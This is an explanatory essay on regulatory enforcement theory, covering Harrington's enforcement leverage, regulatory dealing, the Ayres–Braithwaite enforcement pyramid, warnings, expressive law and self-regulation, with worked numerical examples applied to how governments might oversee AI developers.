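Suppose compliance costs the firm 80 per round and its discount factor is 0.9. In the lightly watched group, it violates the rule because it faces no fine. In the closely watched group, the expected fine is 50 per round, which is less than 80, so a firm that considered only the current round would violate there too.

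A firm that looks further ahead compares two plans. If it always violates the rule in the closely watched group, it never gets out, and it pays an average of 50 in every round. In today's money that adds up to 50/(1 − 0.9) = 500. If it complies there, it pays 80 per round but has a 25% chance of leaving after each round. Call the total cost of this second plan *W* for a firm that starts in the closely watched group and *L* for a firm that starts in the lightly watched one. Then

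*L* = 0.9 × (0.8*L* + 0.2*W*)

*W* = 80 + 0.9 × (0.25*L* + 0.75*W*)

The first equation gives *L* ≈ 0.64*W*, and putting this into the second gives *W* ≈ 444. This is less than 500, so the firm complies while inspectors are watching it closely. By the same calculation, it would do so at any compliance cost up to about 90, even though the expected fine is only 50. The difference of 40 is Harrington's enforcement leverage, the extra compliance that a regulator gains by treating a firm more harshly after catching it in a violation.

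On average, the firm spends five rounds in the lightly watched group and then four in the closely watched one, so it complies in four rounds out of nine, or about 44% of the time. Inspectors repeatedly catch it breaking the rules but never fine it, so anyone reading the agency's records would conclude that the agency was ineffective.

The agency inspects this firm in one round out of three. If it spread the same inspections evenly over all rounds and fined every violation it found, the expected fine would be 33 and the firm would never comply.

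The scheme works partly because it lets first offenders off. If inspectors also imposed a fine of 100 for violations in the lightly watched group, the firm would pay an average of 20 per round there and have less to gain by returning to it. The highest cost at which it complies under close watch would drop from 90 to 74, so the firm with a cost of 80 would stop complying altogether. A firm with a cost below 20, however, would start to comply all the time. Leniency towards first offences therefore suits rules that are expensive to follow much better than cheap ones.

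As in Scholz's game, the threat has to be credible on the few occasions when it matters. If firms think there is only a chance *q* that inspectors will fine a violation they find in the closely watched group, the highest cost at which a firm complies falls from 90 to 90*q*. A firm with a cost of 80 complies only if it puts *q* at 89% or more. The agency can go for years without fining this firm, but it can't let the firm suspect that it treats violations in the closely watched group like those in the other one. The reputation models of the previous section therefore still apply, but to what happens after a second offence.

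There is some evidence that agencies sort firms like this. *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006), a laboratory test of Harrington's model, cites a study of American pulp and paper mills in which regulators inspected a mill more often for one or two quarters after finding a violation. Data on Canadian petroleum storage sites also fit the model, though inspections had only a small effect on later violations.

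Cason and Gangadharan also mention a version with a third group, for habitual offenders, that firms can never leave. This version can greatly reduce violations. But if inspectors sometimes mistake a compliant firm for a violator, every firm eventually ends up in the third group, and the agency has to inspect all of them in every round.

### Doubts about the model

Harrington assumed that all firms are identical and that the agency knows what compliance costs them. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, found that Harrington's results depend heavily on these assumptions and may not hold when costs are uncertain.

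In the example above, every firm with any compliance cost violates the rule while in the lightly watched group, even if compliance costs it only 12. That firm would always comply under evenly spread inspections with an expected fine of 33, but it complies only 44% of the time under Harrington's two-group scheme. If costs are spread evenly from 0 to 60, even inspections produce 56% compliance and Harrington's scheme produces 44%. If costs are spread evenly from 40 to 90, even inspections produce none and Harrington's scheme still produces 44%. So an agency that doesn't know its firms' costs can't tell whether leniency is increasing compliance.

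Friesen kept the two groups but had the agency move firms into the second one at random. The agency never inspects the first group, and it releases a firm from the second as soon as an inspection finds it complying. Her formulas imply that the agency could hold the same firm at 44% compliance by inspecting it in about one round in five instead of one in three. The scheme can't reach high rates of compliance, though, and an agency would have to explain to a firm with a clean record why it had moved that firm to the second group.

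Harrington's paradox may also be smaller than he thought. Cohen (1998), in *Monitoring and Enforcement of Environmental Policy*, cites an average compliance rate of 75% in the US pulp and paper industry in the early 1980s, but adds that a 1979 study found that only 200 of 921 sources thought to be compliant really were. That is better than the result Heyes cites from the same year, but still low enough to leave much less compliance to explain.

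Cohen thinks fear of the agency's target list is unlikely to be the only reason firms comply. Some overestimate the danger. In one survey he cites, small producers of hazardous waste greatly overestimated the chance that the government would monitor them. This compliance could disappear as firms gain experience, but leverage would survive because it does not depend on a mistake.

### Regulatory dealing

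In 1999, Anthony Heyes and Neil Rickman proposed a different explanation for the same facts. An agency often deals with one firm in several areas, such as air and water pollution, or at several plants. It can tolerate violations in one area or plant in return for compliance in another, which they called regulatory dealing. Winter's *Bartering Rationality in Regulation* similarly describes an agency's basic bargaining chip as its ability to refrain from using its full authority.

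Heyes gives an example in which compliance costs 15 in each of two areas and the largest possible fine is 10 per area. An agency that detects and punishes every violation gets no compliance, because the firm would rather pay 10 than 15 in each area. If the agency instead offers to ignore one area in return for compliance in the other, the firm can pay 15 to comply in one area or 20 in fines for violations in both. It chooses to comply, so the agency gets 50% compliance without imposing any fines.

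If compliance costs 8 in each area, the deal leads the firm to comply in only one, when it would otherwise have complied in both to avoid fines of 10. As with Harrington's scheme, the agency has to know something about costs to tell whether tolerance is wise.

Suppose that the cost of complying in each area varies independently between 0 and 40. With a maximum fine of 10, punishing every violation gets 25% compliance and dealing gets 37.5%. With a fine of 20, both policies get 50%. With a fine of 30, punishing gets 75% and dealing still gets 50%. Dealing therefore suits agencies with weak powers, and an agency that kept dealing after lawmakers raised its fines would not get the full benefit of the increase.

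In both models, the agency lets known violators off because doing so increases compliance overall. Heyes points out that private lawsuits against these violators could therefore reduce compliance and harm the environment. In Harrington's model, suits over violations that the agency had let pass would have the same effect as fining first offenders, and could push firms with high compliance costs into permanent violation. This argument assumes that the agency is lenient as a strategy. If it is lenient because it is short of staff, private suits add to the pressure on firms.

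A regulator can use the models of Harrington and of Heyes and Rickman to defend almost any record of inaction, which is a reason to be careful with them. A strategic agency differs from one that is simply inactive because it treats repeat offenders worse or gets something in return for its tolerance. If the agency publishes its inspections, outsiders can check whether it treats repeat offenders worse. Deals are much harder to check, especially informal ones.

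### Whether AI firms fit the models

Scholz and Harrington had in mind industries with many plants and fairly stable technology, but some of their assumptions suit the AI industry better. Scholz expected cooperation to be easiest when inspectors meet the same firms often. He cites 1,515 sites per inspector at OSHA, which had a reputation for strictness, and 63 at California's milk and dairy inspectorate, which had a reputation for cooperation. An agency that oversees a few large AI developers could have a ratio much closer to the dairy inspectorate's. Flexibility is also most useful when nobody can specify in advance exactly what a firm should do, as is the case with safety testing for new AI models.

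Raymond's objection is also less serious when there are few firms, since an agency can study the costs of five companies one by one. But the agency would have to keep doing so, because the cost of complying may be quite different for the next model.

Frequent releases are no obstacle to cooperation if the agency can evaluate each model quickly. In Scholz's game, a round lasts as long as the agency needs to find out what the firm did. If this takes two years instead of one, the firm's discount factor per round falls from 0.8 to 0.64. By the same arithmetic, it falls to 0.41 at four years, which is too low for cooperation in his first example, and rises to 0.89 at six months. A company has little reason to care about an investigation into a model it has already replaced twice.

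Rules for AI are also new and likely to change. Scholz found that small random changes slow the spread of cooperation without preventing it. An expected change is worse, because firms stop cooperating before it arrives if they foresee that cooperation will no longer benefit them, for example when the government plans to weaken sanctions. Tightening the rules with every generation of models could have a similar effect by raising the threshold, as in the example where an extra cost of $150 moved it to 0.92.

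The weakest point of this view may be the agency's own incentives. Scholz calculated that if political support for leniency is worth as much to the agency as preventing 26 tons of pollution, the agency in his first table will be flexible whatever the firm does. The firm then evades every year, which he describes as the enforcement equivalent of capture by industry. The popularity of AI products and the hope of investment could easily give a government an equally strong incentive to be lenient.

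Bowles's estimate that about 5% of firms are incorrigible fits a market of six large AI developers badly, because 5% of six is less than one firm. There may be no incorrigible firm to punish, or there may be one that serves so much of the public that punishing it would harm many people. Six firms can also coordinate more easily than six thousand. Scholz notes that a well-organized industry with its own specialized regulator can jointly offer a lower standard of compliance, and that the regulator does better by accepting the offer than by fighting every firm. He thought a whole industry was unlikely to defy its regulator openly, because doing so would bring heavy sanctions and larger enforcement budgets.

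Harrington's scheme works less well for closely watched firms. It rewards compliance with less scrutiny, which an agency can hardly promise to a company whose every release draws journalists and outside researchers. If the chance of detection were 50% in both groups, the highest cost at which a firm complies would fall from 90 to about 70. Firms with costs below about 70 would comply in two rounds out of three instead of four out of nine, but those with costs between about 70 and 90 would stop complying.

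The firm in Harrington's model violates the rule until inspectors catch it, which takes five rounds on average. That may be acceptable for a paperwork requirement, but not when each round is the release of a new model and the rule is meant to prevent a release that could do severe and irreversible harm. Friesen shows that sorting firms into groups gives no advantage to an agency that wants full compliance, because a firm that always complies has nothing to fear from the closely watched group. Such an agency has to make the ordinary expected penalty larger than the cost of compliance, or use Scholz's strategy and learn what each firm did soon enough to respond before the firm's next release.

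## The enforcement pyramid and what its top must be able to do

In Scholz's game, the agency can treat a firm only flexibly or strictly, but most agencies have more options. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the law professor Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite argued that the options in between do a lot to make the threat of the harshest one believable. Under their approach, responsive regulation, an agency gets tougher step by step if a firm refuses to cooperate, and relents when the firm gives in.

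### From persuasion to the loss of a license

Ayres and Braithwaite drew the steps as an enforcement pyramid. In their example, the agency first tries to persuade the firm. If that fails, it escalates to a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution, a plant shutdown or license suspension, and finally permanent loss of the license. The size of each layer shows how much of the agency's enforcement happens there, and most happens at the bottom.

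The case for starting at the bottom comes partly from Braithwaite's fieldwork in coal mines, drug companies and nursing homes. He met managers who wanted profits but also a good name, and who thought of themselves as law-abiding. Managers who care most about money take advantage of an agency that only persuades, while an agency that mostly punishes turns well-meaning managers into opponents. Punishment also takes up inspectors' time. Braithwaite wrote in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* that a very punitive mining inspectorate "will spend more time in court than in mines".

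Friendly inspectors also learn more. Braithwaite often saw a mine's safety director or a home's director of nursing take an inspector aside to point out a danger that head office had refused to pay to fix. They did this partly because they thought it was right and partly because they expected helpful staff to escape punishment. The second reason disappears if the agency never punishes anyone. AI regulators probably need such tips even more than mine inspectors do.

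### Why a ban on its own is a weak threat

According to Ayres and Braithwaite, it is not uncommon for an agency's only effective power to be suspending or withdrawing a license. Taking a television station off the air, for example, is so drastic that the agency can do it only for the most extraordinary offenses, which leaves the station little reason to worry about ordinary ones. They compare such an agency to a country that has nuclear weapons but no conventional forces.

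We can put this in numbers. In the first section's example, a firm's future compliance was worth 80 to a regulator with a discount factor of 0.8, so the regulator carries out a threat only if doing so costs it less than 80. Suppose that it can prove every violation and has these options:

| Step | Loss to the firm | Cost to the regulator against a first offender | Cost to the regulator after the firm has defied every milder step |
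|---|---|---|---|
| Warning letter | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fine | 100 | 15 | 15 |
| Suspension of the product | 300 | 120 | 50 |
| Ban | 1,000 | 300 | 75 |

A regulator that has only the ban never uses it on a first offender, because 300 is more than 80, so the firm can violate the rule in every round. Adding a fine of 100 deters a firm that saves 12 by violating, but a firm with a lucrative product might save 150 and would pay the fine each time. With all four steps, this firm gets a warning for its first violation and a fine for its second. It then stops, because the regulator is now willing to suspend the product and the firm would lose 300 to save 150. A firm that saved 400 would stop only when it faced the ban.

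All of this depends on the last column, which assumes that the public will more readily accept a harsh sanction against a firm that has defied milder ones. Ayres and Braithwaite think it will, if the agency is patient and gives the firm plenty of warning. If voters love the product and would blame the regulator anyway, the last two columns are the same and the top two steps are useless.

Compliance also depends on how far the regulator steps back down. If one round of compliance returns the firm to the bottom of the pyramid, the firm that saves 150 can violate twice, comply once and start again, so it complies in only a third of rounds. If the regulator remembers and goes straight to suspension the next time, the firm complies from then on. Ayres and Braithwaite discuss the political theorist Robert Goodin's maxim "Forgive but never forget", but they reject repeated punishment of firms that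 have returned to compliance because it makes the state look unjust.

The pyramid also discourages stalling. Langbein and Kerwin showed in 1985 that a firm may gain by resisting a rule it could afford to follow, because resisting postpones the cost and may persuade the agency to accept a cheaper deal. Resisting is no longer worthwhile if each month of it brings the firm closer to the next step of the pyramid.

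### Agencies that rarely use their powers

If the theory is right, agencies with a very severe top sanction should seldom need to use it. When Braithwaite and his colleagues classified 96 Australian regulators by how they enforced the law, they found a group that had enormous powers but hardly ever used them or prosecuted anyone. The Reserve Bank, for instance, could take over banks, and the Broadcasting Tribunal could revoke licenses. Ayres and Braithwaite later called these agencies "benign big guns" and suggested that the more severe an agency's top sanction is, the more the agency can achieve by talking.

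They admitted that the data could not show whether these agencies achieved their goals. An agency captured by the industry it regulates would also leave its powers unused, so capture could explain the pattern too. The same 96 agencies were more cooperative when they regulated few companies in a single industry and hired many inspectors from it. Ayres and Braithwaite point out that these conditions also make capture easier. The same conditions would probably hold for most AI regulators. To address capture, Ayres and Braithwaite propose making public interest groups a full third party in dealings between the agency and the firm.

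An agency can also bluff. The sociologist Keith Hawkins found that British water pollution inspectors exaggerated the consequences of prosecution and dwelt on the humiliation of a court appearance, because the fines were tiny. Ayres and Braithwaite doubted such a bluff would last long in a country where companies sue as readily as they do in the United States. They thought one famous victory over a powerful corporation could maintain an agency's image, and one defeat in court or one political retreat could ruin it.

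Frequent small fines don't have this effect. Ayres and Braithwaite criticized OSHA for fines that annoyed firms without frightening them. In *Enforcement Policy and Corporate Misconduct* (1997), Scholz reported that workplaces became safer after OSHA imposed a penalty, but that the size of the penalty hardly mattered. He attributed this to the inspection, which drew managers' attention to dangers they had overlooked. He also found that cooperative enforcement, with fewer but heavier punishments, reduced injuries more than routine deterrence did. This is some of the better evidence for the pyramid, although it concerns accidents that firms would like to avoid anyway. Scholz also supports middle steps because a moderate penalty makes it easier to restore cooperation when one side has mistaken the other's error for defiance.

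### What warnings do for an agency that can prosecute few firms

Norway's pollution authority sent a warning to almost every violator it found and prosecuted only firms that ignored the warning. Nyborg and Telle (2003), in *The Role of Warnings in Regulation*, explain how this can help an agency that cannot afford many prosecutions, even though a firm that will get a second chance seems to have little reason to comply the first time.

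In their example, each of 1,000 firms can comply at a cost of $20,000, and the agency has $100,000 per period for prosecutions. It divides the money equally among the violators, and each dollar it spends on a case adds two dollars to the penalty, up to a legal maximum. With five violators, each pays $40,000 and would have done better to comply. With ten, the penalty equals the cost of complying. With 20, it is $10,000, so violating is cheaper. Universal compliance and universal violation are therefore both stable, as they were for the four AI firms in the first section. Once all 1,000 firms violate, the agency would need more than $10 million, a hundred times its budget, to make compliance worthwhile again.

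Nyborg and Telle then assume that firms make mistakes. A firm that intends to comply has a 0.8% chance of failing, perhaps because its staff are careless. On average eight firms fail per period, but there is an 18% chance that more than ten do. If that happens, the penalty drops below $20,000, every firm decides to violate in the next period, and the agency loses control. The chance that it keeps control for 15 periods is less than 5%.

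If the agency sends warnings, a firm that fails can still correct its mistake by paying the $20,000 plus the cost of proving that it now complies. It faces prosecution only if it fails twice, which has a probability of 0.008 × 0.008 = 0.000064. The average number of prosecutions per period falls from eight to 0.064, and the chance of more than ten falls to 1.7 × 10⁻²¹.

This calculation is correct, but the tiny number depends on assuming that a firm's second failure is unrelated to its first. A badly run firm will often fail again. If half of the firms that receive a warning fail a second time, the agency prosecutes four firms per period on average, and the chance of losing control is about 0.3%. That is still far below 18%, so the general conclusion holds.

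Firms in the model don't wait for the warning, because a firm that waits still has to pay the $20,000, plus the cost of proof. However, Nyborg and Telle assume that the agency audits every firm in every period and that delay is worth less to the firm than the cost of proof. They acknowledge that warnings may help less when violations are hard to detect. With the first section's compliance cost of 12 and 40% chance of detection, a firm that waits for a warning pays 0.4 × (12 + the cost of proof) on average, so waiting is cheaper than complying at once if proof costs less than 18.

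An AI company might gain a lot from delaying compliance if that let it release a model several months earlier. A policy of warning AI firms first would therefore need frequent inspections, or perhaps a limit of one warning per firm. The theoretical model also assumes so many firms that no single one affects the penalty. With only six firms, two or three could deliberately exhaust the agency's budget.

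### What Australian firms noticed

The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), which enforces competition and consumer law, was a good subject for a test because it was explicitly committed to the pyramid around 2000. In 2004 and 2005, the political scientist Vibeke Lehmann Nielsen and the legal scholar Christine Parker sent a questionnaire to 2,321 of Australia's largest businesses and received 999 usable replies.

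Nielsen and Parker (2009), in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, measured how firms thought the agency had reacted to them at each stage of an investigation. They found little evidence that it had answered cooperation with leniency and resistance with toughness. Where it had, they found a little evidence that firms behaved better and none that their attitudes improved. They also tested a "restorative justice" version of the theory, which puts more emphasis on getting firms to accept responsibility and repair the harm. This version had clearer effects on attitudes but none on behavior.

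These results only weakly support the theory, but they are not strong evidence against it, because a strategy that firms rarely experienced could have had little effect on them. The more worrying finding for regulators is that an agency can adopt the pyramid as its policy without most firms noticing.

Parker and Nielsen (2011), in *The Fels Effect*, used the same survey to sort 898 firms by their opinion of the ACCC. They found that 415 saw it as threatening but not very fair or flexible, and 312 did not find it threatening. Only 171 (19%) thought it was both strong and fair, the combination the theory recommends. These firms had better attitudes to compliance and managed it better, but a firm's resources and management style probably mattered more than its opinion of the regulator. The survey relied on firms' own reports at a single time, so firms that already took the law seriously may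 have thought better of the ACCC for that reason.

### The compliance trap

Parker (2006) found that fines can be smaller than the profits from breaking the law, a problem that skillful use of the pyramid cannot solve. *The “Compliance” Trap* draws on 83 interviews with ACCC staff, lawyers and businesspeople, and focuses on four cases against cartels, groups of competitors that secretly fix prices or share out customers. Interviewees considered these cases among the agency's most successful, yet the estimated profits of a cartel in electrical transformers were more than twice the penalties, and those of a cartel in fire protection were more than 50 times as large.

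The ACCC made up for this by using publicity, long investigations and cases against individual managers as, in effect, its own middle steps. When it pursued the freight company TNT, it opened the final negotiation at A$23 million and settled the same afternoon for A$6 million. Someone who knew the company's side said the weekly newspaper stories may have been a bigger reason to settle than the cost of the lawsuit.

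But the publicity implied that price-fixing was immoral, and many executives disagreed. TNT admitted the conduct for the purposes of the settlement, then publicly denied any guilt. Heads of large companies attacked the ACCC in the press and complained to ministers, including the prime minister. The government reappointed the agency's chair, Allan Fels, for three years and eight months instead of the usual five, and left his deputy's post vacant for three years.

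Parker calls this the compliance trap. Without political support, an agency achieves nothing by going easy on firms and loses the power to be tough if it uses that power. Such an agency can't count on the lower costs in the last column of the table above. Parker expects disputes over what compliance means to be common in the first years and decades of a regulatory system, and AI regulation is at that stage.

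Parker recommended a full range of sanctions, including criminal ones, mainly because they show that society takes the offense seriously. Australia later made cartels a crime, but Competition Policy International's *Education Before Enforcement* describes University of Melbourne research that found weaknesses in the assumptions behind the change about fear of prison and the stigma of a criminal case. Adding a harsher sanction at the top of the pyramid may not be enough to change how an industry sees the rule.

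### Several regulators, missed signals and Braithwaite's replies

*Really responsive regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008) criticizes the enforcement pyramid on the grounds that firms often answer to several regulators at once, and that some firms do not read the signals a regulator sends. Suppose an AI company finds a flaw in its chatbot. If it reports the flaw, the AI agency will let it off with a warning, which saves the company 20. But there is a 30% chance that a privacy authority will read the report and impose a fine of 100. Reporting therefore costs the company 10 on average, so it stays silent, and the AI agency may later treat its silence as defiance.

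Missed signals can also cause escalation that neither side wanted. If a company's legal department files a warning letter as routine mail, the fine that follows will look arbitrary to the company's managers, who may appeal. The agency then takes the appeal as further resistance and moves up another step.

Braithwaite has answered some of these points by adding to the theory. On political support, Parker reports Braithwaite's condition that the law itself must be just, because otherwise most of the talk at the bottom of the pyramid will be about whether the law is right. She thinks this condition should appear "in capital letters on every page" of any discussion of the subject. The condition means that the theory helps least where people disagree most about the rules.

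Braithwaite's *Responsive regulation* proposes a "pyramid of networked escalation" for regulators that face powerful corporations. A weak agency that can't escalate alone brings in partners at each step, such as other agencies or campaign groups. Having several regulators can then be an advantage if they coordinate. The network is less useful when the government opposes enforcement.

Braithwaite also lists later studies as evidence that the approach works, including a 2016 systematic review of research on deterring corporate crime. He is skeptical of replacing sanctions with rewards. Braithwaite (2002) argues in *Rewards and Regulation* that firms tend to play games with regulators in a way they can't with competitive markets, so punishment is more useful than reward.

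### Judging an AI regulator by its pyramid

An agency that can only write letters or ban a product lacks middle steps, like the broadcasting regulator whose only power is to take a station off the air. For AI firms, middle steps could include fines (which the EU's AI Act provides for), compulsory outside testing, a pause on new users or the suspension of a single feature. Braithwaite thought regulators should rely heavily on persuasion in industries that change faster than detailed rules can, which would make the bottom of an AI regulator's pyramid very wide.

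The regulator need not always start at the bottom of the pyramid. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (3)* (2020) describes regulators of new energy efficiency requirements who started out strict and relaxed once they had learned how firms behaved. Starting strict seems safer when a first violation could do severe harm.

To use the top of the pyramid, a regulator needs the legal power to ban a product, the staff to win a long court case, and ministers who will support it when users complain. For evidence of whether it can, outsiders can look at the last time a large firm refused to comply and whether the agency went further than a fine.

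A regulator can help a firm know which step of the pyramid it is on by telling it in writing what it has done wrong, what will happen next and on what date, and what would return it to the bottom. It should make sure the letter reaches the people who decide when to release the next model. The Australian survey suggests that the regulator should also ask firms afterwards what they thought it was doing.

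## The view that rules can change conduct without enforcement

In the models so far, a firm complies because a regulator might punish it, either now or after a few more violations. Some legal scholars and economists think that a rule can change behavior even when everybody knows that nobody will enforce it. They call this the expressive function of law. The rule might change how people expect each other to behave, or what they regard as acceptable. Courts, insurers, investors, customers and employees may also enforce it in the regulator's place.

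### Expecting others to follow the rule

In *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law*, McAdams (2000) imagines a country where drivers have not settled on a side of the road. If the government announces "drive on the right" without threatening a penalty, drivers expect each other to keep right, so each is safest doing the same. The announcement creates a focal point, an outcome that stands out so clearly that people expect each other to choose it.

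The idea also covers some conflicts. Suppose a smoker and a nonsmoker meet in a waiting room, and each can insist or give way. In McAdams's payoffs for such conflicts, both lose 2 if they both insist and cause a scene. If only one insists, that person gets 2 and the other gets 0. If both give way, they compromise and each gets 1. With nothing to guide them, people insist a third of the time, so one meeting in nine ends in a scene. After a smoking ban, the smoker expects the nonsmoker to insist and does better by giving way, so the nonsmoker in effect enforces the law without the police.

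McAdams acknowledges that unenforced rules do not always change conduct. If everyone already drives on the right, an unenforced order to drive on the left would probably change nothing. Only sanctions will stop people who gain from breaking a rule whatever others do. People may also refuse to be the first to comply if they would suffer badly when others did not.

These limits matter for AI firms, which mostly face rules that cost them money. Suppose there are six firms, compliance costs each of them 12, and there is no regulator. Customers and employees compare the firms, so a firm that breaks the rule loses 3.5 for every rival that follows it. If all five rivals comply, breaking the rule costs 17.5, which is more than 12, so the firm complies. If no rival complies, breaking the rule costs nothing, so the firm violates it. Both outcomes are stable, and publishing a rule could by itself move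 the industry from violation to compliance.

Now suppose compliance would cost one of the six firms 20. That firm violates the rule, because it can never lose more than 17.5 by doing so. Each of the other five still has four compliant rivals and would lose 14 by violating, so they keep complying. If compliance would cost two firms 20, each of the other four has only three compliant rivals and would lose 10.5 by violating, so they all stop complying. A rule without penalties could therefore produce five compliant firms or none, depending on a single company's costs.

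### Voting laws with token fines

Some of the best evidence for expressive effects comes from elections. Some Swiss cantons once required citizens to vote, with fines so small that they were only symbolic, and later abolished the requirement. Funk (2007), in *Is There An Expressive Function of Law?*, tracked turnout in the cantons over time and found that it fell significantly after the repeal. The drop varied widely between cantons and was closely related to their turnout beforehand.

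Funk also found that introducing postal voting, which makes voting easier, had no effect on turnout. This makes her main result more convincing, because if citizens had been weighing the effort of voting against a tiny fine, reducing that effort should have raised turnout. It seems more likely that the law had supported a sense of duty, which the repeal weakened.

A repeal shows what happens when an old norm loses its legal backing, but AI rules are new. A closer parallel is the Indian state of Karnataka, which made voting compulsory in 2015 with no penalty for not voting. The University of Georgia's *‘Toothless’ compulsory voting can increase voter turnout* reports that the law raised turnout in village elections by 6.5 to 14 percentage points. Fear of later enforcement is a weak explanation for the increase, because voters gain nothing by preparing early for a possible fine.

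Most people already approve of voting, which probably helped. Carbonara, Parisi and von Wangenheim (2010), in *Inexpressive Law*, model new laws that conflict with entrenched social norms and show that they can fail to have any expressive effect. A rule that requires AI developers to hold back a finished model for months of testing may be in this position, since investors, customers and many engineers admire companies that release quickly.

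### A mild fine that people chose

Tyran and Feld (2006), in *Achieving Compliance when Legal Sanctions are Non‐deterrent*, tested weak sanctions in a laboratory public goods game, in which each player decides how much to pay into a common pot that benefits everyone.

Suppose three players have 20 points each, and every point put in a pot gives each player half a point. If all three contribute everything, each ends up with 30. A player who keeps the 20 points while the others contribute everything gets 40. A fine of 14 for keeping the points cuts this to 26, so contributing is better. A fine of 4 leaves the player with 36, so a selfish player still keeps the points.

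Tyran and Feld compared severe fines, mild fines and no fines in an experiment. The mild fine did not achieve compliance when the experimenters imposed it, but compliance was much higher when players could choose it by voting. The vote led players to expect others to cooperate, and players tended to comply if they expected many others to do so. Fear of punishment can't explain the difference, because the mild fine was the same in both cases and too small to deter anyone.

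This supports McAdams's point about expectations, but it is discouraging for a regulator that writes a weak rule on its own and hopes firms will respect it. An industry that chooses its own rule may do better. However, companies usually join AI codes one at a time and can stay out if they dislike the code. The outcome of a vote covers everyone, including those who voted against it, so a voluntary code gives its members less reassurance about their competitors.

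### From people to companies

Studies of voters and students may overstate how much unenforced rules change companies' conduct. Voting takes perhaps an hour, whereas the AI firm in the running example pays €12 million to comply. Voters also lose nothing if their neighbors stay at home, but a company that delays a product can lose customers to one that doesn't.

Far more outsiders watch a large company than watch any one voter. Suppose a bank buys AI services only from suppliers that follow a published standard, and the contract is worth 40 to the supplier. If the bank is certain to notice a violation, the supplier will comply at a cost of 12 even if the regulator never opens a case. If the bank has only a 25% chance of noticing, the expected loss from violating is 10, so the supplier violates. Customers, insurers and investors can do the regulator's job only if they can find out what the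 firm is doing.

American pollution data show how much such information can matter. Under a 1986 law, factories had to report their releases of more than 400 toxic chemicals, many of which were otherwise unregulated, and the government first published the figures in June 1989. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) describes two studies of the effects. One found that the stock value of reporting firms fell by $4.1 million on the day of publication. The other found that the firms with the largest falls later cut their emissions more than others in their industry. Investors had penalized firms for legal pollution, but the reporting itself was compulsory, so this is evidence for outside pressure backed by a disclosure law with some force.

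In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency asked companies to cut releases of 17 reported chemicals from 1988 levels by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. The agency offered favorable publicity and a little technical help, and did not penalize companies that didn't join or missed the targets. Releases of the 17 chemicals fell by 42% between 1991 and 1994, compared with 22% for the other reported chemicals.

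The 20-point difference may overstate what the program achieved without sanctions. Releases of the 17 chemicals had already fallen by 40% between 1987 and 1992, so much of the decline began before the program. Critics also accused the agency of overstating its results. Maxwell and colleagues suggest that companies may have read the program as a sign that the agency would regulate these chemicals next.

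### Self-regulation to keep a law away

Companies may restrain themselves because they fear a rule that does not exist yet. In Maxwell and colleagues' model, firms first decide how much to cut pollution voluntarily. Consumers then decide whether to pay the cost of organizing a campaign for a stricter law.

In a simplified version, a strict law is worth 100 to consumers and costs the industry 60, plus 10 for lobbying against it. If campaigning for the law costs consumers 30, they gain 70 from a campaign. The industry can prevent the campaign by voluntarily providing 70 of the 100. If its costs rise in proportion, this costs it 42, which is 28 less than the law and lobbying together. If campaigning costs consumers 60, the industry needs to provide only 40.

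The effect disappears when campaigning costs more than 100, because consumers would never start and firms would have nothing to prevent. It can also disappear when campaigning is very cheap. To prevent a campaign, firms would then have to provide almost everything the law would demand, and Maxwell and colleagues show that firms may prefer to fight the law instead. Each firm would also like the others to make the cuts, so self-regulation happens in more cases if firms can coordinate.

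The model assumes that firms can't reverse their voluntary cuts, for example because they have rebuilt their factories. An AI company can drop a testing policy much more easily, and it has a strong incentive to do so once lawmakers lose interest.

To test the model, Maxwell and colleagues compared US states from 1987 to 1992, using membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation. States with more members per person had lower toxic releases per dollar of manufacturing output. This fits the model, but companies in those states may also have customers and employees who care more about the environment, so the result doesn't clearly separate fear of a future law from social pressure.

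Amihai Glazer and Henry McMillan published a similar model of prices in 1992, which Saglam (2018), in *Self-Regulation Under Asymmetric Cost Information*, restates and extends. A monopolist sets its price, and each of *N* legislators then decides whether to propose a bill to regulate it. Drafting and promoting a bill costs its sponsor *K*. The law would bring each legislator a benefit *B*, which is larger the more the firm overcharges. Every legislator would like somebody else to do the work, so they propose bills at random, and the chance that at least one does is

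1 − (*K*/*B*)^(*N*/(*N* − 1))

With 100 legislators and a cost of 2, lowering the price reduces the risk as follows.

| Firm's price | Benefit of a law to each legislator | Chance of a bill |
|---|---|---|
| Full monopoly price | 10 | 80% |
| Somewhat lower | 4 | 50% |
| Much lower | 2.5 | 20% |
| Lower still | 2 | 0 |

Glazer and McMillan found that a firm threatened with regulation always charges less than an unthreatened one. The firm faces no threat if a bill would cost its sponsor at least as much as the sponsor would gain from it, even when the firm charges the full monopoly price. Below that cost, a weaker threat can produce more restraint. When Saglam raised the cost of a bill in simulations, the firm cut its price further, probably because a given price cut now removed more of the risk of regulation.

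Both models assume that the future law would bind the firm. A firm that expects a law to go unenforced has little reason to regulate itself to prevent that law. This kind of self-regulation therefore depends on firms believing that the law would be enforced, and a government with a long record of unenforced rules should expect less of it.

### Agency threats

A regulator can also make threats without any law behind them. Wu (2011), in *Agency Threats*, defends this practice for industries that are changing quickly, when the facts are unclear and a formal rule might lock in a mistake. He assumes that such threats, which include warning letters, speeches and private meetings, are unenforceable. He finds them much harder to justify in settled industries, where an agency knows enough to write a rule. By this test, AI is an obvious candidate for regulation by threat.

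Wu's main example also shows when a threat stops working. In 2004 Michael Powell, who chaired the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), told internet providers in a speech to respect four "Internet Freedoms", such as letting customers use the applications they chose. The agency had made no such rule. Brito (2014), in *“Agency Threats” and the Rule of Law*, describes what followed. The FCC investigated Madison River, a small telephone company that had allegedly blocked internet calls, and the company paid $15,000 to end the case without admitting anything. In 2008 the agency tried to enforce a similar policy statement against Comcast, a far larger company. Comcast went to court, and in 2010 the judges ruled that the agency had no jurisdiction.

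Madison River had good reason to settle, since $15,000 is less than a lawsuit costs. A large AI developer can afford to fight in court, as Comcast did. Once it wins, every other firm knows that the regulator can't carry out its threat, as in the reputation models where one visible failure ends a bluff.

Wu's other example, clothing falsely labeled as bamboo, may better illustrate ordinary deterrence. He describes warning letters that led to formal cases against manufacturers. Brito found that the Federal Trade Commission had acted against four manufacturers in August 2009, before it wrote to 78 retailers in January 2010. The retailers could already see what happened to companies that the agency pursued.

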